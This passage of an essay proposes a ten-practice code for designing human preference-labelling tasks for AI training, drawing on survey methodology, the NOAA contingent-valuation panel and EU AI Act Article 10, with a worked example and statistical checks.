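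The panel also put the burden of proof on the survey's designers, who had to show, among other things, that people's answers responded to the scale of the damage. A similar test could work for preference labels, which often have no correct answer to check against either. A developer could plant one serious error in some replies and three in others. If the replies with three errors win just as often, annotators probably aren't paying much attention to accuracy.

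The controversy continued after the guidelines, as the panel had expected. Three years later, *Was the NOAA Panel Correct About Contingent Valuation?* (Carson, Hanemann and colleagues, 1996) described "a highly charged debate" about whether the surveys were valid. Large sums depended on the answer, and Exxon had sponsored a symposium whose papers were highly critical of the method.

Some of the panel's rules are open to criticism too. When a design choice was unclear, the panel preferred the option that produced lower values, to offset people's tendency to overstate what they would pay. Arrow and colleagues acknowledged that this might overcorrect and let a polluter pay too little. They also wanted long personal interviews, which would make a survey worth its cost only after a relatively major spill. And they listed several goals that even the best existing surveys had not met.

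### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act regulates labelling only for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Their developers must manage training, validation and testing data to suit the system's purpose. Under the European Commission's *Article 10*, this includes design choices, the origin of the data, preparation such as annotation and labelling, and assumptions about what the data are supposed to measure.

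Article 10's requirement about assumptions could be useful for preference labels. If a developer writes "we assume that the chosen reply is the one a typical user would find more useful", a regulator can ask for evidence. But Article 10 does not specifically require developers to randomise the order of responses, offer ties or try a second design.

These duties do not apply yet because an amendment called the Digital Omnibus on AI, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them. According to the National Law Review, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in areas such as employment, education and credit assessment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices.

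Even then, Article 10 will not directly cover most preference data for chatbots. The Act's separate rules for general-purpose models require developers to document their training data but not to test whether labels depend on task design. A company that builds a hiring tool on such a model has Article 10 duties for the tool. If the company does no training of its own, it could cite a provision quoted in Davenport's *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act* to argue that these duties cover only its test data. Article 10 might then not cover the labels used to train the underlying model.

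### A code of ten practices

The ten practices below combine the survey guidance, the NOAA panel's guidelines, Payne and colleagues' 1999 guidelines on measuring constructed preferences, and the experiments on annotation. No organisation has adopted them as a standard. In the evidence column, "strong" means experiments with annotators support the practice, "moderate" means the support is less direct, and "weak" means it comes from small studies or expert advice.

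| Practice | Fault it addresses | Evidence | Cost | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. State the purpose | Annotators guess which standard to apply | Moderate | A few hours of discussion | Annotators repeat the developer's opinion |
| 2. Pretest the instructions | People misread a term or miss a definition | Weak | About a dozen interviews | The wording suits the testers better than the annotators |
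| 3. Randomise the order of responses and items | Position or neighbouring items favour one response | Strong | Almost nothing | The effect becomes noise that nobody measures |
| 4. Offer ties and opt-outs | Forced choices look like preferences | Moderate | Fewer labels with a winner | People opt out to avoid thinking |
| 5. Show a range of responses first | Irrelevant cues sway people who don't know what to expect | Weak | A few minutes per annotator | The examples change people's preferences |
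| 6. Test alternative attribute lists | Splitting or omitting an attribute changes its influence | Moderate | Extra scores for a sample | The developer keeps the list that gives the result it wanted |
| 7. Set time limits from pilots | Hurried people judge by what they can see quickly | Moderate | Higher pay per label | Annotators think harder than users would |
| 8. Repeat some items | Guesses look like settled preferences | Strong for measurement, untested for filtering labels | A few hundred labels | The developer drops people who changed their minds for good reasons |
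| 9. Run a second design on a subset | The effect of the main design stays hidden | Strong for tweets, moderate for comparisons | About a thousand labels | A nearly identical second design gives false reassurance |
| 10. Publish the instrument | Critics can't tell what the labels mean | Weak | Little money, but some loss of secrecy | Annotators learn the answers to test questions |

A useful statement of purpose specifies whose judgment counts and whether the labels are meant to predict a reaction, apply a policy or help decide how the model ought to behave. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the answer people liked was often not the one that looked human, so "choose the more natural reply" would be a poor substitute for such a statement.

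Pilots can improve a task's design as well as its wording. *PrivacyAlign*, the dataset about how AI agents handle private information, used practice rounds among its researchers and then three pilots with five people each. As a result, the final task had simpler instructions, showed people fewer items at a time and warned them about contradictory answers.

A pilot can also show how long people need without a time limit. Designers should base the limit on the slower annotators' times, because a limit set at the median would cut off half of the annotators. That effect may partly explain why so many workers in the AWU-CWA and TechEquity survey found the "average estimated time" too short.

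How many people opt out depends on the question. Eckman, Plank and Kreuter report that in the 2022 tweet experiment, fewer than 3% of the annotators offered a "don't know" option chose it, and the overall distribution of labels did not change. Arrow and colleagues report that when national surveys offer "don't know", nearly a quarter of people choose it on most attitude questions. Choosing between two tones of voice is closer to an attitude question, so a developer should expect more opt-outs there. Asking a sample of the annotators who opt out why they did so would help distinguish indifference from boredom.

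Annotators should learn the range of possible responses from practice prompts, without any hint about which replies are good. Even then, this preparation may shift their preferences, as happened when Carlson and Bond's participants read a list of hotel features. A developer could check for such a shift by having some annotators skip the preparation and comparing their preferences with those of the others.

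The developer should randomise the order of the responses and record the order each annotator saw, so that any position effect can be measured later.

Before testing a second design or attribute list, the developer should decide which version will supply the main labels. Otherwise it could run both and keep whichever gives the more convenient result. The second design should be one a critic would accept as a fair alternative.

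When the developer publishes the instrument, it should include screenshots and the dates of any changes to the instructions. It can hold back the test questions until collection ends, and it should leave out details that could identify annotators.

### One task from start to finish

In this made-up example, a developer wants one label for each of 20,000 pairs of replies to people nervous about something they have to do soon. Each pair has a warmer reply and a blunter one, like the replies to the panicking presenter.

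The stated purpose is to predict which reply people in that position would prefer. The developer recruits people who have recently been nervous about something similar and asks, "If you had sent this message, which reply would you rather have received?" Twelve people try the task while thinking aloud. Four say they are choosing the reply a chatbot *ought* to give, so the developer adds "Answer for yourself" to the question.

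In an untimed pilot with 50 people, half of the comparisons take less than 60 seconds and 95% take less than 150. The developer sets the time limit at 150 seconds and pays by the hour.

Before the main task, annotators read six replies to someone nervous about a driving test. The replies range from one line to a full page and from brisk to gushing. In the main task, the order of the pairs is random, as is the order of the two replies within each pair. The buttons are "first reply", "second reply", "no preference", "both bad" and "cannot judge".

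The developer also tests two attribute lists on 300 of the pairs. One group of annotators scores each reply for warmth and advice, and another scores it for warmth, correctness and practicality. If a plain average of the scores often gives different winners under the two lists, the choice of list matters, and the developer should not use a plain average without justifying the weights.

About a week after their first answer, annotators see 400 of the pairs again. They give the same answer 80% of the time.

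standard error = √(0.8 × 0.2 / 400) = 0.02

95% margin = 1.96 × 0.02 = 0.039, or about 4 percentage points

The rate for the whole dataset is therefore probably between 76% and 84%. This calculation treats the 400 results as independent, but some annotators are more consistent than others. If 40 annotators each repeat ten pairs, and results from the same annotator have a correlation of 0.1, the variance is 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.1 = 1.9 times as large, and the margin grows from 4 points to about 5.4.

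Annotators who judge the same pairs twice could give matching answers 80% of the time for at least two reasons, even if they always pick one of the two responses. They might have a favourite in every pair and choose it 89% of the time (0.89² + 0.11² ≈ 0.80), or they might have a firm preference on 60% of pairs and choose at random on the rest (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.80). Asking a third time would not distinguish these explanations, because both predict three matching answers on about 70% of pairs. Having several people repeat the same pairs would be a better check. If the changed answers are concentrated on certain pairs, those pairs may have no clear winner.

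For the second design, the developer randomly assigns some annotators to a screen that shows one reply above the other instead of side by side. They label 1,000 pairs that other annotators have labeled on the main screen. The warmer reply gets 48% of labels on the main screen and 54% on the second screen. The remaining labels go to the blunter reply or the other buttons.

standard error of the difference = √(0.48 × 0.52 / 1,000 + 0.54 × 0.46 / 1,000) = 0.022

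95% margin = 1.96 × 0.022 = 0.044, or about 4.4 percentage points

The layout therefore seems to have shifted the answers by 2 to 10 points. The developer had decided beforehand to treat a shift of more than 5 points as serious, but there are too few labels to tell whether the shift is that large. Collecting four times as many labels for each screen would halve the margin of error. Whatever it decides, the developer should publish both percentages, because a critic who saw only the 48% would not know that the warmer reply had won a majority on another reasonable screen.

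### Judging first and seeing an AI's analysis afterwards

A developer might also want to show annotators an AI's analysis of the two replies. This could help them notice something they missed, but they might also defer to it. Eckman, Plank and Kreuter describe a similar problem in surveys, where people who see their previous answer tend to say it still applies. In an experiment by Beck and colleagues, people checked figures that an AI had taken from a table of emissions. Eckman reports in *Data Quality, Data Centric AI* that people's existing attitudes to AI best predicted whether they caught its errors. People also accepted more mistakes when correcting them took more effort.

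*PrivacyAlign* has annotators answer before they see an AI-written comparison of the options. They read a scenario and two actions that an AI agent might take, such as two versions of an email. They mark whether each version reveals sensitive information or leaves out something important, choose the one they prefer and explain why. After they submit these answers, they see the comparison, which lists the information in each version and points out what appears in only one. The comparison makes no judgment about privacy, and annotators may then revise any of their answers.

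This protects the first judgment, but the analysis can still influence the final one. For example, a list of details that appear in only one email may make that email look indiscreet. Reading the same list may also make two annotators agree more often when they revise their answers. A developer who uses this method should keep both sets of answers and report how often annotators changed them and in which direction.

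Pairs of annotators in *PrivacyAlign* agreed on the preferred response 78.1% of the time. However, *PrivacyAlign* had kept only response pairs for which at least two of three AI judges agreed that one response was better, which probably removed many close cases.

Annotators also agreed 75.8% of the time on whether a response left out something important. That is much less impressive than it sounds, because they marked only 16.5% of responses this way:

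agreement expected by chance = 0.165² + 0.835² = 0.72

The researchers point out that annotators couldn't see the agent's full records, so they noticed an omission mostly when the other response included the missing information. Showing the records to some annotators would reveal how much not seeing them affected the labels.

### Objections to a code

A code might entrench poor practice. The NOAA guidelines influenced both later research and the way federal agencies used contingent valuation, so a mistake in such a document could spread widely. But professional codes can change. AAPOR members amended theirs, *The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026), in June of that year. The evidence ratings in the table above should also change as researchers test the practices on preference labels, and practices that fail should be dropped.

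The code is less likely to entrench a bad design if it requires evidence instead of a particular layout. If it required every project to use two screens, developers would have to do so even after someone found a better layout. Requiring developers to compare two designs would help them find a better one. A developer could still satisfy that requirement with a trivial change, such as the colour of a button, but publishing both designs would at least expose this.

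Most of these practices are cheap. The worked example adds 2,000 labels to the original 20,000, or 10%: 600 for the attribute lists, 400 for the repeats and 1,000 for the second design. At a dollar each, the extra labels cost $2,000, plus the cost of pilots and staff time. Giving annotators more time could cost more. If the average comparison took 75 seconds instead of 60, total wages would rise by 25%.

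Small projects can't always afford this, and a sample of 1,000 might be larger than their whole dataset. They can still state the purpose, randomise the order, offer ties and publish the instrument at little cost. Rothschild and colleagues likewise recommend that, when AI is used in surveys, the amount of human review should match the risks and the resources available. A developer collecting labels on medical advice has more reason to pay for the full set of practices than one collecting comparisons of poems.

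The objection that a code imposes its authors' values is partly right. The NOAA panel's preference for low estimates was a judgment about which mistake would be worse, and it favoured the companies that had to pay. The ten practices are not neutral either. Longer time limits and a preview of possible replies encourage careful judgments, which may not suit a developer who wants to predict what people will like at a glance. That developer should be free to skip both practices and explain why.

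Repeating questions and using a second task design could also lead developers to overvalue stability. Annotators may change their minds because they have thought of something new, and a question that always gets the same answer may still be the wrong one to ask. Under the code, developers should therefore report instability rather than delete every label that changes.

A developer who follows all ten practices still chooses the question, the annotators and the second design. On contested subjects, it could borrow the NOAA panel's idea of advance approval. For example, before collecting labels on how a chatbot should discuss abortion, it could ask groups on both sides to comment on the question and propose an alternative. If they can't agree on one wording, the developer can test both.
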